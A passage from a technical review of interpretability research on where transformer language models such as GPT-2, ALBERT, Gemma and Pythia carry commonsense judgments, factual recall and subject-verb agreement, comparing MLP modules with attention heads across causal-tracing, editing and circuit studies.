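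On the PEP3k validation statements, editing GPT-2 XL at the verb in layers 6 to 8 worked best, raising the score from 77.1% to 95.1%. On 20Q, editing at the subject in layers 2 to 6 worked best, raising the score from 74.7% to 92.3%. The verb remained best on the PEP3k test statements, but on the 20Q test statements the object did better than the subject. The best layers did not always match the traces. For the object on PEP3k, they were layers 3 to 5, well below the tracing peak at layer 12. Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to where edits work for encyclopedic facts too, so these editing results can't confirm a location.

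The editing experiments show how closely an edit is tied to the word where it was made. Gupta and colleagues replaced one word of each corrected PEP3k statement with a similar word, as in "Dirt absorbs oil" for "Soil absorbs oil", and checked whether the edited model gave the right label. Before editing, the model did so for 21% to 23% of these variants.

| Edited word | Similar subject | Similar verb | Similar object |
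|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 28% | 57% | 59% |
| Verb | 57% | 34% | 71% |
| Object | 58% | 54% | 28% |

Each edit still worked reasonably well when another word changed, but poorly when the edited word itself changed. The edited layers seem to respond to a particular word more than to its meaning, since an edit that corrected the model's information about soil should also have worked for dirt.

The edits also affected statements they should have left alone. After the verb edits, only 57% of statements with an unrelated object, such as "Soil absorbs fire", kept their earlier label. Verb edits are especially prone to this because the model's state at "absorbs" can't depend on the object, which comes later. The edit can only make the model more inclined to answer "True" or "False" whatever the object is.

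Finally, Gupta and colleagues traced the statements that the edits had corrected. With noise on the verb, the AIE at the verb's last token was 0.468 in the model they had edited at that token, and 0.200 in a copy they had repaired by further fine-tuning instead. The two figures come from different models rather than from one model before and after editing, and each is based on fewer than 70 statements. But the traces of the further fine-tuned copy resembled those from before the repair, so editing probably did raise the effect. They say this confirms the link between tracing and performance. A more modest explanation is that MEMIT changes the MLP weights so that the state at the verb leads to the correct label. Restoring that state should then recover the label, wherever the model had processed the statement before the edit.

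## What carries commonsense when the answer depends on context?

Whether "Soil absorbs oil" is plausible depends only on the statement itself. Other commonsense judgments depend on a described situation. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", readers who know about phone calls can tell that "he" is George. If the last word is "successful", "he" is Paul. Both readings use the same knowledge about phone calls, but how it applies depends on the last word.

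Information moves between tokens only through attention, so attention must play some part when the answer depends on context. It is uncertain whether MLP modules also matter, as they did in GPT-2's judgments of bare statements. The evidence suggests that attention heads bring the context to the place where the model forms its answer, and that MLP modules there help to select what fits. This doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, in which attention also transports information. However, only two of the four most directly relevant studies measured MLP modules separately from attention.

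### How one word changes what a pronoun refers to

The sentence about Paul and George comes from Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues' *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023). They studied the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of sentence pairs in which changing one word or phrase changes which noun a pronoun refers to. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities a model gave to "Paul" and "George" as the word filling it.

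The main model was the largest version of ALBERT, with 12 layers of 64 attention heads each. ALBERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and its attention runs in both directions, so the blank can receive information from the words after it. It picked the right noun in both sentences for 63 of 200 pairs, or 31.5%, compared with 94.1% for people.

Yamakoshi and colleagues ran ALBERT on both sentences of a pair. They then replaced the state at one token and layer in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and measured how far the preference between the nouns shifted. For the sentence ending in "successful", the effect is

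$$E = \frac{y_{\mathrm{before}}}{y_{\mathrm{after}}}, \qquad y = \frac{P(\text{Paul})}{P(\text{George})}$$

If "Paul" is three times as likely as "George" before the swap and half as likely after it, *E* is 6. A value of 1 means the swap made no difference.

In the lowest layers, swapping the state at the changed word reversed the model's preference. This effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps began to have an effect at layer 6 for the blank, layer 7 for the remaining words and layer 9 for the two nouns. The paper also describes the remaining words as coming before the blank, so the order of those two is unclear. Replacing "available" with a synonym such as "accessible" had no significant effect, so a change of wording alone doesn't explain the result.

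They then swapped the outputs of single attention heads, as well as the parts from which each head computes its output. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer and position, or 11 under a stricter significance threshold. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so they could follow one head through the network. Heads 8 and 11 carried information from the changed word to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma in one example. Heads 45 and 53 carried it to the two nouns. In the last layer, head 60 attended from the blank to one of the nouns, which determined the answer. They call this a relatively small circuit, though 23 heads are more than a third of the total.

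### Commonsense or any distant context?

Yamakoshi and colleagues tested whether these heads are specific to commonsense by building a matched control solvable by grammar alone. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't ___", the second blank hides the word about success or availability, and the plural verb shows that the first blank refers to "They". Changing "weren't" to "wasn't" makes it refer to George instead.

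In the control, information went more directly, from the verb to the blank. Swaps at the blank had the strongest effect from about layer 7, and swaps elsewhere had little effect. With the commonsense cue, swaps at the two nouns still had a stronger effect at layer 11 than swaps at the blank. Many heads affected only the commonsense sentences, especially in the lower layers and at words other than the nouns and the blank. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that ALBERT may build a rudimentary model of the situation, but they call this evidence preliminary.

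The control shows that the two kinds of sentences use partly different routes, but it removes the need for earlier context as well as for commonsense. Whatever the rest of the sentence contains, "they" fits before "weren't" better than "George" does, so the model can solve the control without using the earlier words. The longer route may therefore serve any answer that depends on distant context. A better control would require the earlier words but no knowledge of the world, as in "Paul wore red and George wore blue. The man in red was ___". If changing "red" to "blue" in the second sentence affected the same heads, those heads would not be specific to commonsense.

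A model could also use word associations as a shortcut, choosing "pie" over "boat" before "was tasty" regardless of the situation. Yamakoshi and colleagues tested this by choosing the noun whose initial vector was more similar to that of the changed word. This method gave the right answer for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT had solved, depending on the measure of similarity. The result makes simple shortcuts unlikely, but ALBERT could have learned associations that this comparison misses.

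None of these experiments measured MLP modules separately. Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped either whole states, which include the MLP contributions, or parts of attention. Swapping attention outputs in all layers up to a given depth largely reproduced the effect of swapping the whole state, which they take to suggest that attention carries the context to the other words. Attention must do this in any transformer, because the state at a word that both sentences share can differ between the runs only through attention. After the swap, the MLP modules at that word process the new information as they would in the other sentence, so the result is compatible with a large role for them.

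### Where the model settles on an answer

In *Towards Quantifying Commonsense Reasoning with Mechanistic Insights*, Joshi, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that determine the choice between two options in phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. Their questions cover 37 everyday activities, such as going bowling or baking a cake. Each lists some steps of the activity and asks whether option A or B comes next.

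For each question, the researchers made a second version with the same options but different earlier steps, so that the wrong option became the right one. They copied the output of one layer from the original run into the second run, held the other layers at their values from the second run, and measured how far the model's preference shifted between options A and B. They used 200 questions, keeping only those that phi-2 answered correctly.

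For the bowling questions, layers 0 to 19 had little effect. The effect began at layer 20 and was largest at layer 26. The pattern was similar for the other activities. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the decision starts at layer 20 and that later layers reinforce it.

The lower layers could still be important despite this result. The method holds the other layers fixed, so it measures only each layer's direct contribution to the output and excludes any effect that passes through later layers. It would therefore not detect an early site like the one in GPT-2 XL.

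The peak may also reflect how phi-2 chooses a letter more than any commonsense knowledge. All 37 activities use the same A-or-B format, which could explain why their patterns are so similar. Phi-2 answered only 60.67% of the questions correctly on average. The estimate used for GPT-2's True/False labels would make about 65% of those correct answers lucky guesses. Tracing encyclopedic facts in the same format would show whether layer 26 has anything to do with commonsense. Joshi and colleagues describe the evidence as a weak signal that localization may exist. They patched whole layers, so their results don't separate the effects of MLP modules from those of attention.

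A larger model that writes out its reasoning settles on an answer at a similar depth. In *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma2-9B, which has 42 layers, and Llama2-7B, which has 32. For example, when asked "Can Harry Potter book a flight on Asiana Airlines?", Gemma writes that Harry Potter is a fictional character and that fictional characters cannot book flights, so the answer is no. The intermediate fact appears in the text, whereas in a two-step factual question the model must find it internally.

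Wang and colleagues converted the outputs of attention and MLP modules into probabilities for possible next words. Just before Gemma answered, information about "yes" and "no" appeared from layer 25, but the right answer didn't clearly separate from the wrong one until layer 34. There, the attention output gave the right answer a probability near 1.0, compared with about 0.1 for the MLP output. Layer 34 in Gemma and layer 26 in phi-2 are both about four-fifths of the way up, and both sites are at the last token of the text so far, where encyclopedic facts have their late site.

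### What the MLP modules contribute

The clearest evidence for MLP modules comes from an earlier point in Gemma's response, just before the word "fictional". Many things are true of Harry Potter, such as his being a wizard, but only some are relevant to booking a flight. Wang and colleagues compared the property the model chose with other candidates, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table summarizes the results for StrategyQA, the dataset they focus on.

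| Step | Token position | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding properties of the subject | The subject in the question | Contain several candidates | Contain several candidates |
| Choosing a property | Just before the property | Contain several candidates, with no clear favorite | Favor the chosen one, most clearly at layer 37 |
| Giving the answer | Just before the answer | Separate right from wrong at layer 34 | Strengthen the right answer in layers 37 and 38 |

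They conclude that attention retrieves the candidates and MLP modules rank them. Converting outputs into words shows only what information is present, so they also removed components and measured the effect. Removing Gemma's layer 37 MLP module lowered the probability of the chosen property by 42%, and removing Llama's layer 20 module lowered it by 52%. Removing the ten most important attention heads lowered the probability of the property or the answer by 30% to 60%, while removing ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%.

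This is good evidence that both components matter. The evidence that those two MLP modules play a special role is weaker, because the main text gives no comparison with removing other MLP layers. An MLP layer is also much larger than an attention head, so the percentages don't show which kind of component matters more.

These MLP effects occur at a different token position and depth from those at the early site. The modules act where the model is about to write the property rather than at the subject. Layer 37 is nearly 90% of the way up Gemma, and layer 20 is a little under two-thirds of the way up Llama. The closest equivalent to the early site is the first step in the table, where the model adds properties to the subject.

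That first step was less prominent in the other two datasets, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because those questions already supply the relevant facts. The first step is also the part of the process that most resembles the early site, and it was clearest in StrategyQA, whose questions seem closer to encyclopedic recall because they often concern named subjects such as Harry Potter, Sony or The Hague.

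### Commonsense relations without a described situation

If context explains why attention matters so much here, attention should matter less for simple commonsense relations, such as the color of a fruit's inside. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such relations alongside encyclopedic ones in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They removed connections between attention heads, MLP modules, the input and the output one at a time. The connections whose removal noticeably lowered the probability of the correct answer form a circuit.

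The table gives results for GPT-2 Medium on the examples used to build each circuit. The full model had the correct answer among its ten most likely tokens for every example, and the last column shows how often the circuit alone did too.

| Relation | Kind | Connections in the circuit | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of an object | Commonsense | 102 | 68% |
| Color inside a fruit | Commonsense | 433 | 20% |
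| Where a person works | Commonsense | 422 | 70% |
| Capital of a country | Factual | 451 | 100% |
| Country of a landmark | Factual | 278 | 60% |
| Language of a country | Factual | 329 | 100% |
| Native language of a person | Factual | 92 | 76% |

On average, the circuits kept 53% of the commonsense answers and 84% of the factual ones. This could mean that commonsense depends on a larger number of weak connections, which the method discards. But three relations are too few to establish that, and the fruit relation accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the commonsense average is 69%. The commonsense collection has only 374 examples, compared with 9,696 for facts.

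The results on separate test examples are even harder to interpret because the full model scored zero on capitals, although the paper lists all 24 capitals in the dataset as known to GPT-2 Medium by the same measure.

Yao and colleagues found both attention heads and MLP modules in their circuits, so attention's role is not limited to tasks that describe a situation. In TinyLLaMA, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, they list the same MLP module, at layer 18, for a factual and a commonsense relation, but different attention heads. The shared module is only weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the model has just 22 MLP modules, compared with 704 attention heads. The circuits also don't separate a component's effects by token, so they can't show whether an MLP module acts at the subject or at the end of the prompt.

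### Does this contradict the MLP account?

The Winograd experiments show where information about the last word ("successful" or "available") goes, but not where the model gets its knowledge about phone calls. Both sentences contain "tried to call", so whatever the model retrieves from those words before it takes the last word into account is the same in both runs, and swapping states between the runs can't reveal it. The model could combine information about the last word with knowledge that MLP modules retrieved earlier, so the experiments don't establish that commonsense, unlike facts, depends on attention instead of MLP modules.

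Gemma's mistakes also suggest that having knowledge and applying it are separate steps. Wang and colleagues examined 167 wrong answers on StrategyQA and attributed 74% to choosing an irrelevant or incorrect property. For example, when asked whether Persephone would be a good consultant to a landscape architect, Gemma described her as the goddess of the underworld and missed her connection with vegetation. In such cases, the right property was usually among the model's five most likely next tokens, so the model often seems to have had the relevant knowledge but failed to select it.

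A researcher could test the MLP account directly by giving a left-to-right model the prompt "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available. The person who wasn't available was". Adding noise to "tried to call" and then restoring MLP outputs there would show whether those modules contribute to the answer. The test would work only if the noise lowered the probability of "George", since a model that relied on a simple association or on word order could answer without the verb. If restoring attention outputs recovered the answer and restoring MLP outputs did not, the result would be evidence against extending the MLP account to this kind of commonsense.

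## Which components carry subject-verb agreement?

Subject-verb agreement is a useful contrast to facts and commonsense because a rule determines both the right answer and the wrong one. In "The authors near the taxi drivers are", the verb must be plural because "authors" is plural. Changing "authors" to "author" makes "is" right and "are" wrong. Linguists call two sentences that differ in one feature like this a minimal pair. Agreement also requires little from memory. The model must register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the prompt, and choose the matching verb form.

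Results from several models are mostly consistent about the last two steps of subject-verb agreement. Attention heads in the upper half of the network move the subject's number to the last token of the prompt, and MLP modules at that token turn it into a verb form. In GPT-2 XL, MLP effects for agreement peak at layers 30 to 35, compared with layer 17 for facts. In at least one model, MLP modules at the subject also contribute, so agreement seems to use part of the same pathway as factual recall.

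### The ratio of wrong to right

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied agreement with causal mediation analysis a year before Meng and colleagues traced facts. They added no noise. They swapped a singular subject for its plural, or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of two verb forms. For a prompt *u*, their measure is

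$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{wrong verb form} \mid u)}{P(\text{right verb form} \mid u)}$$

"Right" and "wrong" always refer to the original sentence. The total effect and the indirect effect of a neuron *z* are relative changes in this ratio:

$$TE = \frac{y_{\mathrm{swap}}}{y} - 1, \qquad IE = \frac{y_z}{y} - 1$$

The total effect is the effect of swapping the subject in the prompt. The indirect effect is the effect of keeping the original prompt but setting the neuron to the value it has in the swapped prompt.

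Suppose that after "The athlete" a model gives "confuses" a probability of 2% and "confuse" 0.1%, so the ratio *y* is 0.05. After "The athletes" the probabilities swap, so the ratio becomes 20. The total effect is 20/0.05 − 1, or 399. If changing one neuron raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.06, its indirect effect is 0.2. Because effects on a ratio multiply, about 33 such neurons would produce the total effect if they acted independently, even though 0.2 is tiny compared with 399.

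The ratio depends only on the difference between the two verbs' logits, so it avoids some of the distortions of raw probability. However, a few very confident prompts can dominate an average of ratios.

Finlayson and colleagues used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. Some of the structures contain an attractor, a non-subject noun that could lead the model to the wrong verb form.

| Structure | Example | Words between subject and verb |
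|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | None |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | None, but an attractor comes earlier |
| One adverb | The kids gently admire | Adverb |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Adverbs |
| Prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Phrase with an attractor |
| Relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Clause with an attractor |

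They tested five sizes of GPT-2, with 6 to 48 layers, as well as Transformer-XL and XLNet. In GPT-2, total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. For a single prompt, an effect of 1,000 means the right form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Adverbs raised the effect, possibly because they signal that a verb is coming, while attractors between the subject and verb lowered it. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects.

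### Two profiles across the layers

When the verb directly followed the subject, the indirect effects in GPT-2 rose steadily toward the top of the network. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again, more notably, in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The curves show the 5% of neurons with the highest effects in each layer, but averaging over all neurons gave curves of the same shape with lower values. In models with random weights, the effects were close to zero above layer 0.

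Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has separate mechanisms for verbs adjacent to their subjects and verbs separated from them. But one mechanism could produce both results, depending on the token position of the intervention, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose they intervened at the subject. If the verb comes next, the subject is the last token of the prompt, so changing its top-layer state directly affects the answer. If one or more words come between them, attention must carry the change to a later token. No attention layers follow the top layer, so a change there must have zero effect, which is what they found.

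XLNet, which had a single profile for all structures, fits this explanation. It normally predicts a word from a placeholder at that word's own position, so the answer never appears at the subject. Finlayson and colleagues instead attribute the single profile to XLNet's training on many word orders.

The explanation fits models that fill in blanks less well. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) applied the same method to English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, using XGLM (a multilingual left-to-right model), multilingual BERT and a BERT-type model for each language. BERT fills in a blank, so its answer also appears at a separate position, yet they found two profiles in every language and type of model. They leave open whether agreement has two mechanisms or one whose output the model uses differently.

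The neurons in both studies are entries in the hidden state, not the intermediate values inside MLP modules. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of these neurons per layer, whereas each of its MLP modules has 4,096 intermediate values. The profiles are therefore better evidence of the depth at which grammatical number matters than of whether MLP modules or attention carry it.

### Neurons shared between sentences and languages

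Sentence structures can have similar profiles without using the same neurons, so Finlayson and colleagues also compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer between structures. In GPT-2 Medium that is about 51 neurons per layer, and two random selections would overlap by about 5%. They then scored how similar the structures are on features such as distance, adverbs and attractors, and found that the overlaps matched these scores best in layer 21 of 24. Choosing the best layer makes the match look closer than it would in a layer chosen beforehand. But that choice wouldn't explain why, in every size of GPT-2, overlap generally rose up to the upper-middle layers and fell sharply at the top.

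Mueller and colleagues took the 30 neurons with the highest effects from the whole model and compared them with two controls, one using common word pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and the other using plausible descriptions such as a red apple and a square television. In English, the agreement neurons for different structures overlapped substantially, but almost none of them appeared in either control.

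This is close to the comparison most of the commonsense studies lack, because it tests both grammar and a simple kind of plausibility with one method in one model. It suggests that the neurons with the strongest influence on agreement don't simply respond to familiar word combinations. It does not show that the two kinds of knowledge use different layers or components, because 30 neurons are about a thousandth of the 25,600 in XGLM. The experiment also had no control with encyclopedic facts.

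In XGLM, the strongest neurons for English and French overlapped more than expected by chance, although most were specific to one language. The overlap was no greater for matching sentence structures than for different ones, which suggests that the shared neurons respond to grammatical number in general. In multilingual BERT, most of the overlaps between languages were not significant.

Looking only at the strongest neurons also misses the effect of the others. In XGLM, swapping 4.5% of the neurons reproduced the total effect for simple English sentences, and swapping 16.5% gave an even larger effect, so the remaining neurons must, on balance, weaken the preference for the right verb. For agreement across a singular relative clause, almost every added group of neurons increased the effect, so the information seems more widely spread when another clause intervenes.

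*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. The units most responsive to subject-verb agreement overlapped with those for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books") and between pronouns and the nouns they refer to.

### The head that carries number

Attention must carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb when the two aren't adjacent, but Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effect of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The effects of different heads nearly canceled out, and the researchers suggest they may be noise. They relate the result to earlier research on attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each token. If their swap changed only these weights, we would expect a weak effect, because a head could read from the subject equally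 strongly in both sentences and still carry a different number.

Replacing a head's whole output gives a much clearer result. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied the 18-layer Gemma 2B. They used pairs of English sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. They copied states and component outputs from one sentence into the other and measured the logit difference between the two verb forms.

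In the lower layers, the noun's state had a large effect. Attention in layer 13 then moved the information to the last token, mainly through one head. MLP modules at the last token, especially layer 13's, made most of the direct contribution to the logit difference. Within that module, one neuron contributed the most. Positive values of this neuron raised the logits of "are" and "were", and negative values raised those of "is", "has" and "was".

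Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the head's outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along one direction. When they added the English direction to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the plural verb became more likely than the singular in Gemma's predictions. Subtracting it in sentences with plural subjects had the opposite effect. This is a stronger test than finding similar heads in two languages, because the English direction has to work in a Spanish sentence. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have comparable heads, and in all three models the head is about three-quarters of the way up the network.

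In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across 29 languages and five model families. Languages that mark person or number on the verb relied on more similar heads than languages that don't. English became more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs change form. The prompts resemble grammar exercises ("Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense: he"), so the same heads may not matter as much in ordinary sentences. The study did not test MLP modules, and Gidi and colleagues note that these may transform or amplify the signal after attention moves it.

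### MLP neurons at the subject

The most complete account of agreement comes from Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B, a model with 16 layers, and looked for individual values inside its MLP modules. They built a circuit with three parts:

- ten MLP neurons at the subject, spread over layers 1 to 12;
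- one attention head in layer 13, which acts at the last token of the prompt;
- eight MLP neurons at the last token, in layers 14 and 15.

The neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but they respond to singular nouns about as much as to words that aren't nouns. Most of the head's effect passes through a single direction in its output, as in Gemma. Some neurons at the last token promote the right verb form, and others seem to oppose it.

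To test the circuit, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues used the gap *G*, the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. They measured how far the gap shrinks when every part of the circuit takes its average value (necessity), and how far it moves toward the other sentence's gap when the circuit takes its values from that sentence (sufficiency):

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{G - G_{\mathrm{average}}}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{G - G_{\mathrm{swapped}}}{G - G_{\mathrm{other}}}$$

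The original gap was 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging out the circuit reduced the gap to 0.76, which made the right verb about twice as probable. The circuit's necessity is therefore 78%, the share of the gap that was removed.

| Components changed | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The attention head alone | 67% | 68% |
| The head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
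| The head and all MLP neurons at the same positions and layers | 83% | 88% |

Eighteen neurons do nearly as well as the roughly 115,000 in the last row. The circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia, where its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. The head alone accounts for most of the effect, but the neurons still matter. Those at the subject come before the head on the same path, so changing the head already removes much of their contribution.

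In a separate, more direct measurement, 21 MLP neurons at the subject were enough at one point in training for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. MLP modules at the subject therefore matter for agreement in Pythia-1B, as they do for facts in GPT-2 XL.

Depth is harder to compare. The ten neurons are spread over three-quarters of the network. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues left the lowest MLP module out of the circuit because removing it damages the model's behavior in general. They think this module may create the representation of number, which later neurons amplify. They built the circuit partly by hand and don't claim it is complete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

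### Noise-based tracing of grammar

None of these studies used the original tracing method. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 XL with Meng and colleagues' settings, using sentences from BLiMP, a large collection of grammatical minimal pairs. The table compares the average effects with the original results for facts.

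| Prompts | MLP effects | Attention effects |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic facts | Peak at layer 17 | Peak at layer 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | Peak at layers 30 to 35 | Peak at about layer 25 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | No clear early site | No clear late site |

For subject-verb agreement, the attention peak comes before the MLP peak, the reverse of the order for facts. This fits the circuits in Gemma and Pythia, where attention transfers the subject's grammatical number and MLP modules in later layers select the verb. Because these studies used different models and methods, the order they share is more informative than any single layer index.

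Niu and colleagues describe the division between the early and late sites as less apparent for subject-verb agreement. The test sentences may partly explain this. Of the four BLiMP sets for subject-verb agreement that suit left-to-right models, two put the verb directly after the subject, as in "This goose isn't". The prompt then ends with the subject, so the early and late sites fall on the same token. Tracing only sentences with words between the subject and verb would show whether the division becomes clearer.

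In the determiner-noun sentences, such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys", the rule requires a plural noun, but many nouns would fit, so the probability of "guys" is likely low even in the clean run. The corrupted word, "those", is also a short function word, so the model has no name to assemble. Either feature could weaken an early site, whatever role MLP modules play in grammar.

Niu and colleagues also repeated the average trace for facts. They found the usual division between MLP modules and attention, and a weaker MLP effect at the late site. They take this to mean that the factual pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues thought. The weaker effect suggests that MLP modules near the output help to produce factual answers as well as verb forms, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for the early site.

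### Why the two methods can disagree

Noise-based tracing and the neuron experiments remove different information. The neuron experiments change the subject's number and little else, for example by replacing "authors" with "author". Noise damages all the information about the word, including that it is a noun that a verb could follow. Suppose noise lowers the probability of "are" from 10% to 2% and of "is" from 1% to 0.2%. "Are" is still ten times as probable as "is", so the preference for the right form is intact. Restoring a state that brings both probabilities back would have an indirect effect of eight percentage points in causal tracing but zero by Finlayson and colleagues' ratio.

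Because of this, the MLP peak at layers 30 to 35 might partly reflect modules that make any verb more likely. That probably doesn't explain the whole peak, since the Gemma and Pythia studies compared the two verb forms directly. Tracing GPT-2 XL with noise but measuring the logit difference between "are" and "is" would settle the question for that model.

The interventions also differ in size and direction. Finlayson and colleagues changed one neuron in an otherwise normal run, so the effect could be small if other neurons carried the same information. Noise-based tracing restores the outputs of ten layers in a damaged run, where that redundancy would not necessarily hide the effect. So the upper-middle peak in the neuron profiles does not contradict the peak at layer 17 for facts. Comparing grammar with facts requires using the same intervention on both.

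### Gradient-based neurons for grammar and facts

Niu and colleagues made one such comparison with "knowledge neurons", the intermediate MLP values that Chen and colleagues also studied. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value *w* and adding up how sensitive the answer's probability was along the way:

$$\alpha = w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma w)}{\partial w}\, d\gamma$$

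To compare kinds of knowledge, they measured how similar the patterns of scores were across *n* prompts of the same kind. They scaled each pattern to length 1, placed the patterns side by side in a matrix, and computed

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix. The result is 1 if all the patterns point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles to each other. For two prompts, it equals the absolute value of the cosine between their patterns.

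| Model | Determiner-noun agreement | 34 factual relations |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

Niu and colleagues conclude from the BERT results that grammar and facts are localized to a similar degree. The LLaMA-2 values also support this, but in GPT-2 every grammatical set has a lower value than every factual relation. Factual relations also differ so much in how localized they are that "as localized as facts" is a weak standard.

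The measure also can't show that grammar and facts share a mechanism. Two kinds of knowledge could each have perfectly consistent patterns in entirely different neurons. Niu and colleagues add that the neurons selected for each were mostly in BERT's topmost layers, and suggest that the same mechanism may handle both. But the method may instead mainly find neurons close to the output. Both tasks end with choosing a word, so they could share that step and differ in everything before it.

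The neurons for subject-verb agreement in the 12-layer version of GPT-2 fit this suspicion. The same five neurons, all in the top two layers, appeared for singular verbs in all four sets of sentences, with and without distracting words. Suppressing them made singular verbs less likely and had almost no effect on plural ones. They seem to promote a verb form after the model has determined the subject's number.

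### Suppressing the number neurons

In BERT, Niu and colleagues found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with other plural words such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but is more common with plural ones. They infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

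Suppressing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word. Across four sets of determiner-noun sentences, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points, with the largest drop from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues argue that if the neurons stored the knowledge, suppressing them should have had a much larger effect.

The small drop shows that no single neuron holds the rule, but it is weak evidence about MLP modules as a whole. BERT has about 37,000 of these neurons, and the rest could easily compensate for the loss of one. In Pythia-1B, averaging out 18 neurons and an attention head together removed most of the preference for the right verb. A fair test for BERT would suppress larger and larger groups of MLP neurons and compare the damage with that from suppressing equally influential attention heads.

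### Edits tested for symmetry and synonyms

Niu and colleagues also use edits made with ROME, which rewrites one MLP layer, to argue against calling these patterns knowledge. They reason that someone who knows a fact can also state it in reverse and paraphrase it, and they tested whether an edited model could do the same.

After an edit changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy. After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for "my toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, between 96% and 100% of the edits succeeded on the original prompt in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, but scores were much lower when the prompt reversed the relation (symmetry) or used a synonym.

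A grammatical edit was just as narrow. Changing "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers" also affected "The authors near the dancers", but not sentences about pilots. The edit had tied a verb form to one subject without changing the agreement rule.

Two features of the symmetry test make failure less surprising. A model passes the Rome example only if it considers Canada more likely than Italy after "Rome is the capital of". One city could be the capital of both countries, so continuing to answer "Italy" doesn't contradict the edit. (The reverse test, in which the edit makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, avoids this problem because a country usually has only one capital.)

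More importantly, the localized factual association hypothesis predicts that such an edit won't carry over. An edit at "Canada" changes what the MLP modules retrieve at that name, but a prompt that begins with "Rome" triggers a different lookup. The failure is therefore evidence that the edited association works in one direction, but not that it is stored outside the MLP modules. It also doesn't settle whether a successful edit shows where an association is stored.

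### Token patterns or different steps?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP modules store "token expression patterns", regularities about which words make which others likely, and that these aren't knowledge. Part of this disagreement is about the word "knowledge". If knowledge must also hold in reverse and when words are replaced with synonyms, the edited associations don't qualify. Meng and colleagues' claim about where a model recalls "Seattle" could still be true, since a one-way association between tokens also has a location.

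The traces from Niu and colleagues suggest that grammar and facts go through different steps, since the MLP peak for agreement is much higher in the network than the one for facts. Niu and colleagues themselves suggest that the steps may be the same, because the same methods work on both. The difference in peaks makes sense, because the model has to retrieve the city for "Space Needle" from its training, while the form of "authors" already shows that it is plural. Agreement should then need less processing at the subject and relatively more at the end of the prompt.

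Factual recall and subject-verb agreement probably rely on overlapping systems. MLP neurons at the subject contribute to agreement in Pythia-1B, attention carries information to the last token in both tasks, and MLP modules near the output have some effect on facts too. The evidence fits a shared sequence of steps in which retrieval at the subject matters more for facts and selecting a word form matters more for grammar.

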